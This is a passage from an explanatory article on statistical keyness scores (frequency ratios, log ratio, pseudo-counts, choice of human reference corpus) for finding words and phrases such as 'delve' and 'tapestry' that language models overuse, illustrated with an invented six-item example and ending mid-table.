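# Statistical scores for finding words and phrases that language models overuse compared with human writing

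## Counting words in model text and human text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have *tics*, which are words or phrases that a model uses across many unrelated outputs far more often than comparable human writers do. Well-known examples are "delve" and "tapestry" in essays and the name "Elara" for heroines in fiction. Readers notice some tics unaided, but counting words finds more of them. A program counts every word in a large collection of model output, does the same for a large collection of human writing, and combines each word's two counts into one score. Sorting the words by score puts the most likely tics at the top.

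The technique comes from corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text, where it is called keyword analysis. Rayson and Potts, in *Analysing keyword lists*, trace it to Hofland and Johansson, who in 1982 compared a million words of American English with a million words of British English. The scores measure what linguists call *keyness*, or how strongly a word's frequency in one corpus exceeds its frequency in another. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, applied the technique to language models. They generated 2,000 outputs from each model with creative-writing prompts from Reddit, listed the words and phrases whose frequencies most exceeded those in human writing, and used the lists to suppress that overuse.

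Sönning (2023) points out in *Evaluation of keyness metrics* that keyword lists usually contain false hits, and that the user has to pick out the relevant items by hand. Rayson and Potts likewise recommend the method as a starting point for further investigation. They describe a study of how men and women with cancer write and talk about their illness, in which the researchers took the 300 highest-scoring words from each group and examined them in context. Someone looking for a model's tics does much the same, so a score is useful to the extent that it ranks real tics high enough on the list to be read.

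A word's place on a list of overused words also describes the model's output as a whole. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark that ranks models by how much repetitive, formulaic writing ("slop") they produce, counts markers such as "delve" and "tapestry" and compares their rates across many outputs. Under its rules, a single occurrence does not make a text slop.

### Words, phrases and rates

The *model corpus* is the collection of model outputs being examined (corpus linguists would call it the target corpus). The *reference corpus* is the human text that supplies the expected frequencies, and the choice of that text affects every result.

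Before counting words, researchers have to decide which forms count as the same word. For example, they must decide whether "Crucial" at the start of a sentence is the same item as "crucial", and whether "emphasized" counts towards "emphasize". Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, merges the inflected forms of a word but separates parts of speech, so that "patient" the noun and "patient" the adjective have separate counts. Other researchers count the forms as they appear in the text. Either rule can work if researchers apply it to both corpora; otherwise a difference in counting will look like a difference in style.

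Researchers count phrases as *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. A bigram has two words, a trigram has three, and "barely above a whisper" is a four-word n-gram. Because n-grams overlap, a 500-word text contains 497 four-word n-grams. Paech and colleagues delete very common words such as "the" and "of" before counting, which is why their list for one model contains the trigram "heart hammered ribs".

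The two corpora are rarely the same size, so their raw counts can't be compared directly. Instead, we compare *relative frequency*, the number of occurrences divided by the size of the corpus, usually given per million words. A word that occurs 400 times in a million words of model text and 500 times in ten million words of human text has relative frequencies of 400 and 50 per million, so it is much more typical of the model, although the human count is higher. If *a* is the count in the model corpus, *b* the count in the human reference corpus, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the sizes of the two corpora in words, the relative frequencies are *a*/*n*₁ and *b*/*n*₂.

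### The running example

The six items below are used to compare the scores. All the figures are invented. The model corpus has 1,000,000 words in 2,000 outputs, and the human corpus has 10,000,000 words in 20,000 texts, so texts in both average 500 words.

| Item | Model count | Human count | Model, per million | Human, per million | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 60,000 | 550,000 | 60,000 | 55,000 | throughout both corpora |
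| "crucial" | 400 | 500 | 400 | 50 | no breakdown by text |
| "tapestry" | 60 | 20 | 60 | 2 | 55 outputs, 18 human texts |
| "Brannoch" (a character's name) | 45 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 3 outputs, all from one prompt |
| "barely above a whisper" | 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.1 | 12 outputs, 1 human text |
| "lanthanum" (a chemical element) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 output |

Most scores start from a *two-by-two table*, which sorts every word in the two corpora by whether it is the word of interest and whether it comes from model text or human text. The table for "crucial" is below.

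| | Model corpus | Reference corpus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "crucial" | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| All other words | 999,600 | 9,999,500 | 10,999,100 |
| All words | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 11,000,000 |

The program fills in one such table for each word and computes a score from it. Gries (2025), in *Not just frequency*, describes this as the common core of nearly all keyness studies, which differ in the formula they apply to the table. The table does not include the number of texts that contain the word. "Brannoch" would produce the same four numbers if its 45 occurrences came from 45 different stories, so any score that uses only those numbers would be the same in both cases.

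### Sampling variation

Both corpora are samples, so the counts would differ slightly if a researcher ran the same 2,000 prompts again or collected another 20,000 human texts, even if the model and the way people write had not changed. This *sampling variation* matters most when counts are small.

If a model and human writers use a word equally often, each occurrence in two corpora of a million words each is as likely to be in the model corpus as in the human one. If the word occurs only twice in total, both occurrences will be in the model corpus one time in four, so a count of 2 against 0 is weak evidence that the model overuses the word. A count of 400 against 50 is much stronger evidence. Equal use would put about 225 occurrences in each corpus, chance would seldom move that figure by more than 25, and the model corpus would practically never have 400 of the 450.

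The count for "lanthanum", 2 in the model corpus against 0 in the human corpus, is weak evidence of overuse because the program tests the whole vocabulary, and any large corpus contains many rare words. The human corpus in the running example is ten times the size of the model corpus, so under equal use each occurrence has a one in eleven chance of being in the model corpus, and the chance that both are is one in 121. Among 12,100 words that occur exactly twice in the two corpora together, about 100 would have the same 2 against 0 count by chance.

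Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, gives another reason to distrust very small counts, which he takes from the computational linguist Ted Dunning. A corpus ten times as large would contain roughly ten times as many words that occur once or twice, and most of them would be missing from the smaller corpus, so it is largely arbitrary which of these rare words appear in a given sample.

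The coin comparison is too generous, since it treats every occurrence of a word as a separate toss. Texts have subjects, so a story that mentions lanthanum once is quite likely to mention it again. Sönning illustrates the effect with an invented word in ten texts of the same kind, each 2,000 words long. The word occurs 0, 0, 4, 6, 6, 10, 18, 20, 30 and 36 times. The total is 130, but without the last two texts it would be 64.

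Kilgarriff measured how much this matters in real text. He randomly divided 820 long texts from the written part of the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, into two corpora. For each word, he computed how far its counts departed from an even split, using a measure that would average 0.5 if individual words, rather than whole texts, had been assigned at random. The average was 18.76 for the ten most common words. It declined for rarer words but was still 1.15 in the rarest group he reported. Chance enters mainly through the selection of texts. *How Random is a Corpus?* (Evert, 2006) makes the same point with the metaphor of a library from which a researcher selects material for a study. Twelve occurrences of a word spread across 12 outputs are therefore better evidence of a tic than 45 occurrences in three outputs.

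### Three different questions

A researcher can ask at least three things about a pair of counts, and different scores answer different ones.

The size of a word's excess depends only on its relative frequencies in model text and human text, not on how much data was counted. "Tapestry" has a large excess because it is 30 times as frequent in model text, at 60 per million words against 2, while "the" has a small one, at 60,000 against 55,000.

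How sure we can be that a difference exists depends on the amount of data. The small excess of "the" is based on 610,000 occurrences, far too many for chance to be a plausible explanation, although Kilgarriff's experiment showed that two samples of the same kind of writing can also differ in this way. Researchers have often confused the size of a difference with the certainty that it exists. In a conference presentation, Gabrielatos and Marchi compared two definitions of a keyword by the linguist Mike Scott. One requires an unusually high frequency, and the other requires a sufficiently small probability that the difference is due to chance. They objected that the field was using the statistical significance of a difference as if it measured the size of the difference.

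A modest excess in a common word can affect more text than an enormous excess in a rare one. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports that "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% predicted from earlier human usage. The ratio of these figures, about 1.5, is too small to make "these" stand out as a sign of machine writing, but the gap between them amounts to about one abstract in six. An earlier study of the same kind, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), used both measures because the gap brings out frequent words and the ratio brings out infrequent ones.

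In Juzek's data, words with high overuse ratios differ widely in how often the model uses them. He gave a model the first halves of 100,000 English news sentences, let it write the rest, and compared a twelve-word window of each continuation with what the journalist had written. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's windows and 16 of the human ones, while "introspective" appeared in 24 of the model's and none of the human ones. Both are among the ten most overused words by ratio, but the model used "emphasize" in about one continuation in twenty and "introspective" in about one in 4,000.

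The number of separate texts that contain an item also matters. Sönning distinguishes how often an item occurs in a kind of writing from how widely it is spread across the texts. A tic, as defined above, must be both frequent and widespread to some degree, since it has to recur in unrelated outputs.

Broadly, frequency ratios measure how much a word's frequency differs between the two corpora, and log-likelihood measures how strong the evidence is for a difference. Log-odds with a Dirichlet prior and the conservative estimates that Evert recommends in *Measuring Keyness* are meant to reflect both. Gries doubts that any single number is enough and would separately measure a word's frequency, the strength of its link to one corpus, and its spread across the texts.

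### Which of the six items are tics

We can judge a score only by comparing it with an answer reached another way, here the judgment of a sensible reader who has looked at the outputs. That reader would call three of the items tics: "crucial", "tapestry" and "barely above a whisper".

Similar patterns are well documented for the first two in real text. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) cites earlier findings that two OpenAI models used "tapestry" at more than 100 times the human rate, and that "crucial" was among the common words that became more frequent in biomedical abstracts in 2024. "Barely above a whisper" occurs only 12 times in the model text, but each occurrence is in a different output, and the phrase occurs only once in ten million words of human text. Paech and colleagues also list "voice barely above a whisper" among the clichés they found in model fiction.

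The model uses "the" slightly more often than the human writers do, but the word is not a tic because the definition requires "far more often". A difference this small could easily come from a different mix of subjects or genres.

"Brannoch" is a false candidate, although a name can be a tic. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and found that the same few names, including Elara and Elias, recurred across them. Before any countermeasure, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had on average a 7.3% chance of sharing a name. Brannoch, by contrast, appeared in three stories, all from one prompt. Each story repeated the name about 15 times, as stories do with their characters' names. If the name also appeared in answers to unrelated prompts, it would count as a tic.

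That leaves "lanthanum", which occurs twice in a single output. The likeliest explanation is that the output was about chemistry.

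## Choosing the human reference corpus

Every score measures how much model text differs from one particular body of human text, so changing the reference corpus also changes the list of candidate tics. For example, "lanthanum" would not stand out if the human corpus consisted of chemistry papers.

The frequency ratio shows why. It is a word's relative frequency in the model corpus divided by its relative frequency in the reference corpus, and it is the product of two other ratios:

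model ÷ reference = (model ÷ comparable human text) × (comparable human text ÷ reference)

Comparable human text is what people would have written in the same genre, on the same subjects and in the same years. Only the first ratio on the right measures overuse by the model. In the running example, "crucial" occurs 400 times per million words in model text and 50 times in human text, a ratio of 8. Suppose the rate in comparable text is also 50. If a researcher replaces the human corpus with chat messages, where the word occurs 5 times per million, the ratio rises to 80. The extra factor of 10 comes entirely from the difference between chat and the kind of text the model wrote.

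Corpus linguists have tested how much the reference's *register* matters, meaning the variety of language that belongs to a situation, such as academic prose or news. For each of two applied linguistics programmes in North America, they compared the faculty's published research with three references: other research in applied linguistics, newspaper and magazine articles, and fiction. Some keywords appeared with every reference, but the lists also differed substantially. The applied linguistics reference was better for finding what was particular to each programme, while news and fiction were better for finding words typical of academic writing. Likewise, comparing a model's essays with fiction would give high scores to words that are merely typical of essays.

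Researchers looking for the vocabulary of language models have used four kinds of reference, and each lets something other than style into the score.

### General word-frequency lists

The easiest choice is a ready-made list of word frequencies. Speer's *wordfreq*, a free programming library, supplies such lists for more than 40 languages. It combines eight kinds of source: Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web text, Twitter, Reddit and a miscellaneous group. For each word, it drops the highest and lowest frequencies, averages the rest, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across all words. English has seven sources, so each average uses five.

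Combining sources avoids the bias of any single one. According to ConceptNet, a blog that covered an early version of the library, lists based on Wikipedia alone misrepresent how common words are outside an encyclopedia. But the average of several sources does not describe any real kind of writing, so a model's essays will score high against it on any word that essayists use more than Twitter users do.

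Differences in subject matter cause the same problem. Ronacher, a programmer, compared word frequencies in his AI coding sessions with those in wordfreq and found "habitat" and "absurd" heavily over-represented. Both were names of internal projects, which he had to remove by hand.

The list also omits rare words. The large lists, available for 14 languages including English, cover words that occur at least once per 100 million words, and the small lists stop at once per million. The basic function returns a frequency of 0 for an unlisted word unless the user sets a minimum. A second function reports frequencies on the *Zipf scale*, the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. It also returns 0 for an unlisted word, although a Zipf value of 0 should mean one occurrence per billion.

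These defaults can determine where a rare word ranks on the list. Suppose that "Brannoch", which occurs 45 times per million words in the model corpus, is not in wordfreq. With the basic function, calculating its ratio requires dividing by zero. If the researcher converts the Zipf value of 0 back into a frequency, the ratio is 45,000. If the researcher sets the minimum to the lowest frequency in the large list, as Speer suggests, the ratio is 4,500. Neither ratio is based on a count of the name in human text.

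Phrases have the opposite problem because the library estimates their frequency from the frequencies of their separate words, on the assumption that those words often occur together. It gives "owl-flavored" a Zipf value of 3.3, about two occurrences per million words, which Speer acknowledges is a huge overestimate. With a reference frequency that inflated, a phrase that a model overuses could look ordinary. Paech and colleagues use different references for words and phrases in their Antislop profiles.

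The wordfreq frequencies describe usage up to about 2021. Speer explains why she stopped updating them in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*. Model-generated text now fills the open web, one of the library's main sources, and skews the counts. X, formerly Twitter, no longer offers its raw data, and Reddit sells its archives at a price she can't afford. She also objects to generative AI and does not want to do work that could benefit it.

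The early end date is mostly an advantage for finding tics, because the list predates ChatGPT. But words that people have started using since 2021 will look overused in a model's output.

### Human text of the same genre

Matching the genre of the human corpus to that of the model outputs removes much of the difference caused by genre. *SlopBench* uses a separate human corpus for each of its four domains, all written before ChatGPT appeared. It compares these corpora with 19,928 outputs from 18 models on 112 writing tasks.

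| Domain | Human corpus | Size in words | Human em dashes per 1,000 words | Median em-dash score of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 50,046 messages sent by employees of Enron | 5.98 million | 0 | 50 |
| Essays | 60,000 blog posts | 22.4 million | 0.026 | 100 |
| Social posts | 120,000 tweets | 1.63 million | 0 | 50 |
| Workplace chat | 250,000 Discord messages from open-source projects | 3.51 million | 0.041 | 100 |

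The em dash shows the largest and most consistent gap. The models' average rates run from 1.5 to 16.5 per 1,000 words, and even the lowest rate for any model in any domain is twelve times the highest human rate. Some of this gap may have little to do with style, because the Enron emails and the tweets are old, and a program that counts em dashes misses those typed as two hyphens. *SlopBench* therefore treats the em dash as a signal relative to these corpora, not as a general rule about machine writing.

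The scores in the last column come from a rule that the benchmark applies to 16 fixed constructions, including "reach out", "circle back" and "delve". A construction scores 0 if the model uses it no more often than the human corpus does, and 100 if the model uses it at least three times as often. Between those points the score rises linearly, so twice the human rate scores 50. If the model uses a construction that never occurs in the human corpus, the score is 50.

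Four domains and 16 constructions make 64 combinations. The median score across the models was 0 for 33 combinations and 100 for 15. Another 12 were excluded because neither the human writers nor the models used the construction. Three received the flat 50, and only one other, the "not X but Y" construction in essays, scored between 0 and 100. The scale distinguishes degrees of overuse only between one and three times the human rate, and the typical model was nearly always outside that range. A construction that a model uses three times as often as people do gets the same score as one that it uses 300 times as often.

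Because the score is a flat 50 when the human corpus has no examples, models score lower for em dashes in email than in essays, even though the human emails contained fewer of them. The models score 100 in essays, where the blog writers used the em dash very rarely, but only 50 in email, because the Enron employees never used it. A single em dash in the Enron corpus would have doubled the email score.

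Tics depend heavily on the kind of writing and the models, as "delve" and "tapestry" show. Both words have a median score of 0 in every domain where the benchmark scores them, so at least half the models use them no more often than the human writers. But the two OpenAI models mentioned earlier used "tapestry" far more often than people do.

These corpora match the genre only loosely. Enron's emails are older workplace writing, tweets in 2009 had a strict character limit, and blog posts differ somewhat from essays. The human writers were not responding to the benchmark's tasks, so their texts cannot show what a person would have written for a particular task.

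Differences in text length can also distort the comparison. *SlopBench* averages each model's rate over its outputs but pools all the words in the human corpus, which gives short outputs extra weight on the model side only. Suppose a model writes one text of 100 words with one em dash and another of 900 words with none. The average of the two rates is 5 per 1,000 words, but the pooled rate is 1 per 1,000. Researchers can avoid this discrepancy by calculating the model and human rates the same way.

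A test of vocabulary diversity in the same benchmark shows that the choice of reference can even reverse a conclusion. Every model used a more varied vocabulary than the human corpus in every domain (72 comparisons). Earlier studies had found that AI reduces variety, but they compared people's drafts before and after AI editing, or newer models with older ones. *SlopBench* found the widest gap where the human texts were shortest, so differences in length may explain some of the gap, but it persisted in email, where the lengths were closer.

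### Human text from the same prompts

Researchers can control for subject matter more tightly by giving people and models the same starting point, as Juzek did with news sentences in 34 languages. If a prompt asks for a story about a blacksmith called Brannoch, human writers will use the name too, so most of its excess in the model text will disappear.

Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, used this design to check whether models overuse the words that had become more common in Korean research. Five models produced 1,437 abstracts from material published in 2019. In some conditions, a model wrote an abstract from only the title of a real article. In others, it polished or rewrote the original abstract, so each output had its own human counterpart.

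The models' drafts had to be about as long as real abstracts for a fair comparison, because Lee counted the share of abstracts that contain a word, and a longer abstract has more chances to contain it. The first drafting instruction set a length of 300 to 400 characters, but real abstracts usually have 600 to 700, so Lee added a condition with that length. In that condition, many of the words that had risen most in real abstracts appeared in the models' drafts at similar or higher rates.

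The task given to the model also mattered. Polishing text with Lee's editing prompt changed the vocabulary too little to explain the shift in published abstracts, no matter how many authors used a model that way. A researcher who asks a model only to polish human prose will therefore find less overuse of particular words than one who asks it to write from a title.

Even shared prompts do not make the writers comparable in every respect. Journalists follow a house style, and people who answer creative prompts online may be hobbyists, so some of the model's apparent overuse may reflect differences in skill or convention. If the human continuation was in the model's training data, the model may reproduce parts of it, which would make the two texts look more alike than they should.

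### The same genre in earlier years

A researcher can also compare recent writing in a genre with older writing in the same genre, without a sample of generated text. Kobak and colleagues did this for biomedical research in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compared deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. They used 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, covering 2010 to 2024, and defined a word's frequency as the share of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once.

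The expected frequency for 2024 was the word's 2022 frequency plus twice its increase from 2021 to 2022. If the word had become less common, the expected frequency was the 2022 figure. The calculation left out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected word frequencies that year. For example, a word found in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022 would have an expected frequency of 1.6% in 2024.

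They then compared the observed frequency *p* with the expected frequency *q* in two ways:

- frequency gap: δ = *p* − *q*
- frequency ratio: *r* = *p* ÷ *q*

If the word in the example appeared in 4.8% of abstracts in 2024, its gap would be 3.2 percentage points and its ratio would be 3. In the real data, the ratio was 28.0 for "delves" and 13.8 for "underscores". Among more common words, the gap was 5.2 percentage points for "potential" and 3.7 for "crucial".

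If only chatbots raised the frequency of "potential" above its trend, the gap also implies that at least 5.2% of the abstracts went through one. Kobak and colleagues raised this lower bound to 13.5% for 2024 by counting abstracts that contained any of a set of such words. The ratios understate the models' own preferences, because many of the 2024 abstracts were written without a model.

This design largely holds genre constant, but events can still change what people write about. Because of an epidemic, "Zika" had a ratio of 40.4 in 2017, higher than "delves" in 2024. A score computed from the counts alone can't separate content words from style words, so Kobak and colleagues sorted the excess words by hand, without seeing which year each came from. The excess words of the pandemic years were almost all content words, such as "remdesivir". Of the 454 excess words in 2024, 379 were style words,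 mostly verbs.

Lee extended the method to 398,296 Korean abstracts published between 2018 and August 2026. Korean attaches many endings to its verbs, so Lee first merged the forms of each word. Lee then estimated expected frequencies by fitting a straight line to the data from 2018 to 2022, which depends less on any single year than the English method does. Lee also set a minimum expected frequency when computing ratios, so that words almost absent before 2023 would not get arbitrarily high ratios.

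A first run on a year before ChatGPT produced an apparent 33-fold excess for phrases such as "conclusion and suggestions", which were section labels that some journals had begun to print in their abstracts. Lee removed the labels and restricted the analysis to journals that appeared both before and after the change. When the test was repeated on 2022, no style word exceeded its expected share by more than 0.7 percentage points, apart from a leftover label that Lee excluded. The later results are more credible because the method found so little excess in a year with almost no model-written text.

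By 2026 a Korean verb meaning "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, about four times the expected 5.3%. The favoured words also changed quickly. A verb meaning "contribute" fell from 11.9% of abstracts in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026, which Lee considers consistent with authors moving to newer models. A two-year-old list of overused words may therefore reflect a model that few people still use.

### Model text in the reference corpus

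Much recent text is no longer purely human, so using it to avoid differences of period can bring model output into the reference corpus. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* estimates that by December 2025 authors had used a language model on 68% of abstracts and somewhere in the text of 89% of papers. Such text is difficult to filter out. Slashdot quotes Speer as saying that older kinds of spam in web data were manageable and often identifiable, whereas model output passes for real language.

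Contamination pulls the frequency ratio towards 1. Let *R* be the true ratio between model text and human text, and let β be the share of the reference corpus that is really model text. If that text uses the word as often as the model under examination, the measured ratio is

*R* ÷ (1 + β(*R* − 1))

The table applies this to four items from the running example.

| Item | Clean reference | 10% model text | 50% model text |
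|---|---|---|---|
| "barely above a whisper" | 120 | 9.3 | 1.98 |
| "tapestry" | 30 | 7.7 | 1.94 |
| "crucial" | 8 | 4.7 | 1.78 |
| "the" | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.04 |

Model text in the reference corpus lowers the measured ratio most for the words and phrases that models overuse most. If a fraction β of the reference is model text, the measured ratio cannot exceed 1/β, however large the true ratio is. This limit is 10 when a tenth of the reference is model text and 2 when half of it is. The items keep their order in this calculation, but the ratios for "tapestry" and "barely above a whisper" end up so close that sampling variation could easily reverse them.

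Real contamination is less uniform. A paper that an author polished with a chatbot is only partly model text, so 89% of papers does not mean 89% of words. The contaminating text may also come from other models. It then hides the tics they share with the model being examined, but not the tics unique to that model.

A reference from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, avoids this bias but misses later changes in how people write. Some people seem to be picking up chatbots' vocabulary, which would make an old reference exaggerate a model's overuse compared with today's writers. Others deliberately avoid words such as "delve" now that readers associate them with AI, which would make an old reference understate the overuse. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* leaves open which tendency is stronger, but describes both as likely to be smaller and slower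 than the direct effect of editing with a model.

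## Frequency ratios and the treatment of rare words

The simplest scores are the difference or ratio between a word's relative frequencies in the two corpora. They measure *effect size*, or how much the frequencies differ. They are easy to interpret but unreliable for rare words, so researchers have devised several ways to adjust the counts.

### Five measures of size

Let *p*₁ = *a*/*n*₁ be a word's relative frequency in the model corpus and *p*₂ = *b*/*n*₂ its relative frequency in the human corpus. Anthony (2023), in *Common statistics used in corpus linguistics*, gives formulas equivalent to these:

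- difference of relative frequencies: *p*₁ − *p*₂
- frequency ratio: *p*₁ ÷ *p*₂
- log ratio: log₂(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₂)
- %DIFF: 100 × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ *p*₂
- odds ratio: [*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₂ ÷ (1 − *p*₂)]

The odds of a word are its occurrences divided by the occurrences of all other words. %DIFF is the percentage by which the model's frequency exceeds the human frequency. "Tapestry" appears 60 times per million words in the model's text and 2 times per million in the human text, so its frequency ratio is 30 and its %DIFF is 2,900.

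Andrew Hardie, a linguist at Lancaster University, devised the log ratio. In his online introduction, CASS's *Log Ratio*, he explains that each extra point means the frequency ratio doubles, so a ratio of 8 scores 3 and a ratio of 16 scores 4. The scale is also symmetrical, so a word that a model uses twice as often as people scores 1, and a word it uses half as often scores −1. Plain ratios lack this symmetry. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, points out that a halving and a doubling should cancel out, but the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, not 1.

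| Item | Difference, per million | Frequency ratio | Log ratio | %DIFF | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 5,000 | 1.091 | 0.13 | 9.1 | 1.097 |
| "crucial" | 350 | 8 | 3 | 700 | 8.003 |
| "tapestry" | 58 | 30 | 4.91 | 2,900 | 30.002 |
| "Brannoch" | 45 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| "barely above a whisper" | 11.9 | 120 | 6.91 | 11,900 | 120.001 |
| "lanthanum" | 2 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

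The frequency ratio, the log ratio and %DIFF always rank words in the same order. If *r* is the frequency ratio, the log ratio is log₂ *r* and %DIFF is 100 × (*r* − 1), and both rise whenever *r* rises. The odds ratio is *r* multiplied by (1 − *p*₂) ÷ (1 − *p*₁). For a rare word, this multiplier is almost exactly 1, so the odds ratio nearly equals the frequency ratio. Even for "the", which makes up about 6% of the model's words, they differ by only half a percent. For finding tics, the choice among these four scores therefore depends mostly on which one people find easiest to read.

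Ranking by the difference of relative frequencies nearly reverses the order by ratio, putting "the" first and "barely above a whisper" fifth. The difference suits a researcher who wants to know how much text the overuse of a word or phrase affects. The study of excess vocabulary in biomedical abstracts, for example, reported both the difference and the ratio.

All five measures compare only two corpora. To study several models, a researcher has to compare each model's output with the human corpus separately or use one of the few measures that work for more than two corpora. UCREL's *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator*, a Lancaster web tool, also offers these measures.

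### Why linguists turned to ratios

A ratio of 30 means the same thing however much text a researcher counts. With ten times as much model and human writing, "tapestry" would occur about 600 times in the model corpus and 200 times in the human one. Its ratio would still be about 30, but a significance statistic would rise roughly tenfold. Ratios are therefore easier to compare across studies of different sizes than significance statistics are.

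Gabrielatos and Marchi (2011), in *Keyness*, tested how much the choice of score matters. They compared 96 million words from British broadsheet newspapers of 1993 with 156 million words from 2005, and ranked the words typical of 1993 by log-likelihood, the usual significance statistic, and by %DIFF. The two top-100 lists shared only three words. When they repeated the test with two sections of the *Guardian*, of 1 million and 6 million words, the lists shared 38.

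In the broadsheets, "the" ranked second by log-likelihood although it was only 9.7% more frequent in 1993, about the same excess as in the running example. "Serb" and "British" ranked 33rd and 34th on the same list, but "Serb" was 1,496.5% more frequent and "British" only 46.6%. Gabrielatos and Marchi concluded that %DIFF was the proper measure of keyness, but they would apply it only to words whose difference was statistically significant, since even a very large ratio can arise by chance.

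### Ratios from small counts

The ratio of 120 for "barely above a whisper" depends on a single human occurrence. With two occurrences in the human corpus the ratio would have been 60, and with none it would have been infinite. One more human occurrence of "crucial" would lower its ratio only from 8 to 7.98.

The *standard error*, the typical size of a sampling error, shows how the noise depends on the counts. MedCalc, which makes statistics software for medical research, gives a standard formula for the natural logarithm of the odds ratio:

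standard error = √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)

Here *c* and *d* are the numbers of all other words in the two corpora. Both are so large that their terms hardly affect the result, and most of the error comes from the smaller of the word's two counts. Converted back from logarithms, the error multiplies or divides the ratio by 1.07 for "crucial", by 1.3 for "tapestry" and by 2.8 for "barely above a whisper". The formula treats every occurrence as independent, so the true error is larger for words that cluster in a few texts.

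Noise matters more for a ranked list than for a single word, because sorting moves the largest chance overestimates to the top. Suppose the model and human writers use each of 10,000 rare words equally often, once per ten million words. Each word then occurs on average once in the human corpus and 0.1 times in the model corpus. By chance, about 350 of the words would appear in the model corpus but not in the human one, giving them infinite ratios. About 350 more would appear once in the human corpus and at least once in the model corpus, giving them ratios of 10 or more. So about 700 words that the model does not overuse would rank above "crucial".

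In *Simple maths for keywords*, Kilgarriff considers a ratio of 10 unsurprising when it comes from 10 occurrences against 1, but very surprising when it comes from 10,000 per million words against 1,000. *Compute best-practice keyness measures*, the R manual for a program by Evert, describes the log ratios of rare items as spuriously high and strongly recommends combining log ratio with a significance test.

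### Human counts of zero

When an item never occurs in the human corpus, the ratio divides by zero. Dropping every such item avoids this and removes "Brannoch" and "lanthanum" from the list, but it would also remove a phrase that a model used a thousand times and no human writer used, which is the clearest kind of tic. In *SlopBench*, for example, it would miss the em dash in emails, because the Enron employees never used one.

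Gabrielatos and Marchi instead replaced each zero relative frequency with 10⁻¹⁹, so that dividing by it gives an enormous but finite score. In frequencies per million, "lanthanum" would have a ratio of 2 × 10¹⁹. Every item missing from the human corpus then ranks above every item present in it, however few times the model used the missing item. In a question to a software forum, *Dealing with zero frequency items in effect size calculation, keyword analysis*, Geluso (2020) reported that this method and adding 1 to every word's frequency gave noticeably different results.

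Other remedies add small numbers, called *pseudo-counts*, to the observed counts. Hardie's rule, as Anthony reports it, changes only the zeros, replacing each with 0.5. Half an occurrence in ten million words is 0.05 per million, so "Brannoch" gets a ratio of 45 ÷ 0.05 = 900 and "lanthanum" gets 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40. Evert objects that the rule has no mathematical justification.

Evert's own program adds 0.5 to every count and to both corpus sizes:

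log ratio = log₂[(*a* + ½) ÷ (*n*₁ + ½)] − log₂[(*b* + ½) ÷ (*n*₂ + ½)]

This version also corrects a bias. A logarithm falls steeply as a count approaches zero, so unusually low counts reduce the average logarithm more than unusually high counts raise it. For a word with an expected count of 20, the natural logarithm of the observed count is on average about 0.025 too low, and adding 0.5 to the count raises it by about the same amount. When the human count is smaller, as it is for "tapestry", the uncorrected log ratio is on average slightly too high.

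The program in R-universe's *Package 'keyperm'* adds 1 instead of 0.5 by default. The table gives the ratios under the three rules.

| Item | Only zeros replaced, by 0.5 | 0.5 added to every count | 1 added to every count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brannoch" | 900 | 910 | 460 |
| "barely above a whisper" | 120 | 83.3 | 65 |
| "lanthanum" | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| "tapestry" | 30 | 29.5 | 29.0 |
| "crucial" | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
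| "the" | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The order is the same in all three columns. Each rule gives "Brannoch" a finite score but still ranks it first, and each ranks "lanthanum", which occurred twice in one output, above "tapestry", a real tic with 60 occurrences.

Part of the trouble is that the corpora differ in size. Adding 0.5 to every count raises the model frequency by 0.5 per million words but the human frequency by only 0.05, so an item that occurs in neither corpus would score 10, as if the model overused it tenfold. The score for a word missing from the human corpus also grows with the size of that corpus. If the human corpus had 100 million words and still no "lanthanum", replacing the zero with 0.5 would give a ratio of 400 instead of 40. The increase is reasonable in one respect, since absence from a larger corpus is stronger evidence that people rarely use the word.

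Readers cannot always tell from a score's name how a researcher treated the counts. Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, looked for words typical of the interviews that language models wrote about each of ten countries. They call their score a log-odds ratio with an informative Dirichlet prior, a method that uses a different pseudo-count for each word. But the formula they print adds the same constant to every count and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts, without adjusting for corpus size. They compared 400 interviews about one country with 3,600 about the rest, so a word equally common everywhere would score about −2.2 under that formula, while a true log-odds ratio would be close to 0.

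### Adding a constant to both frequencies

Kilgarriff's "simple maths" avoids the problem of unequal corpora by adding a constant *k* to the frequencies per million words instead of the counts. If *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the frequencies per million in the model and human corpora, the score is

(*F*₁ + *k*) ÷ (*F*₂ + *k*)

An item with no occurrences in either corpus now scores 1, whatever the corpus sizes. The constant also changes the order of the list.

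| Item | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
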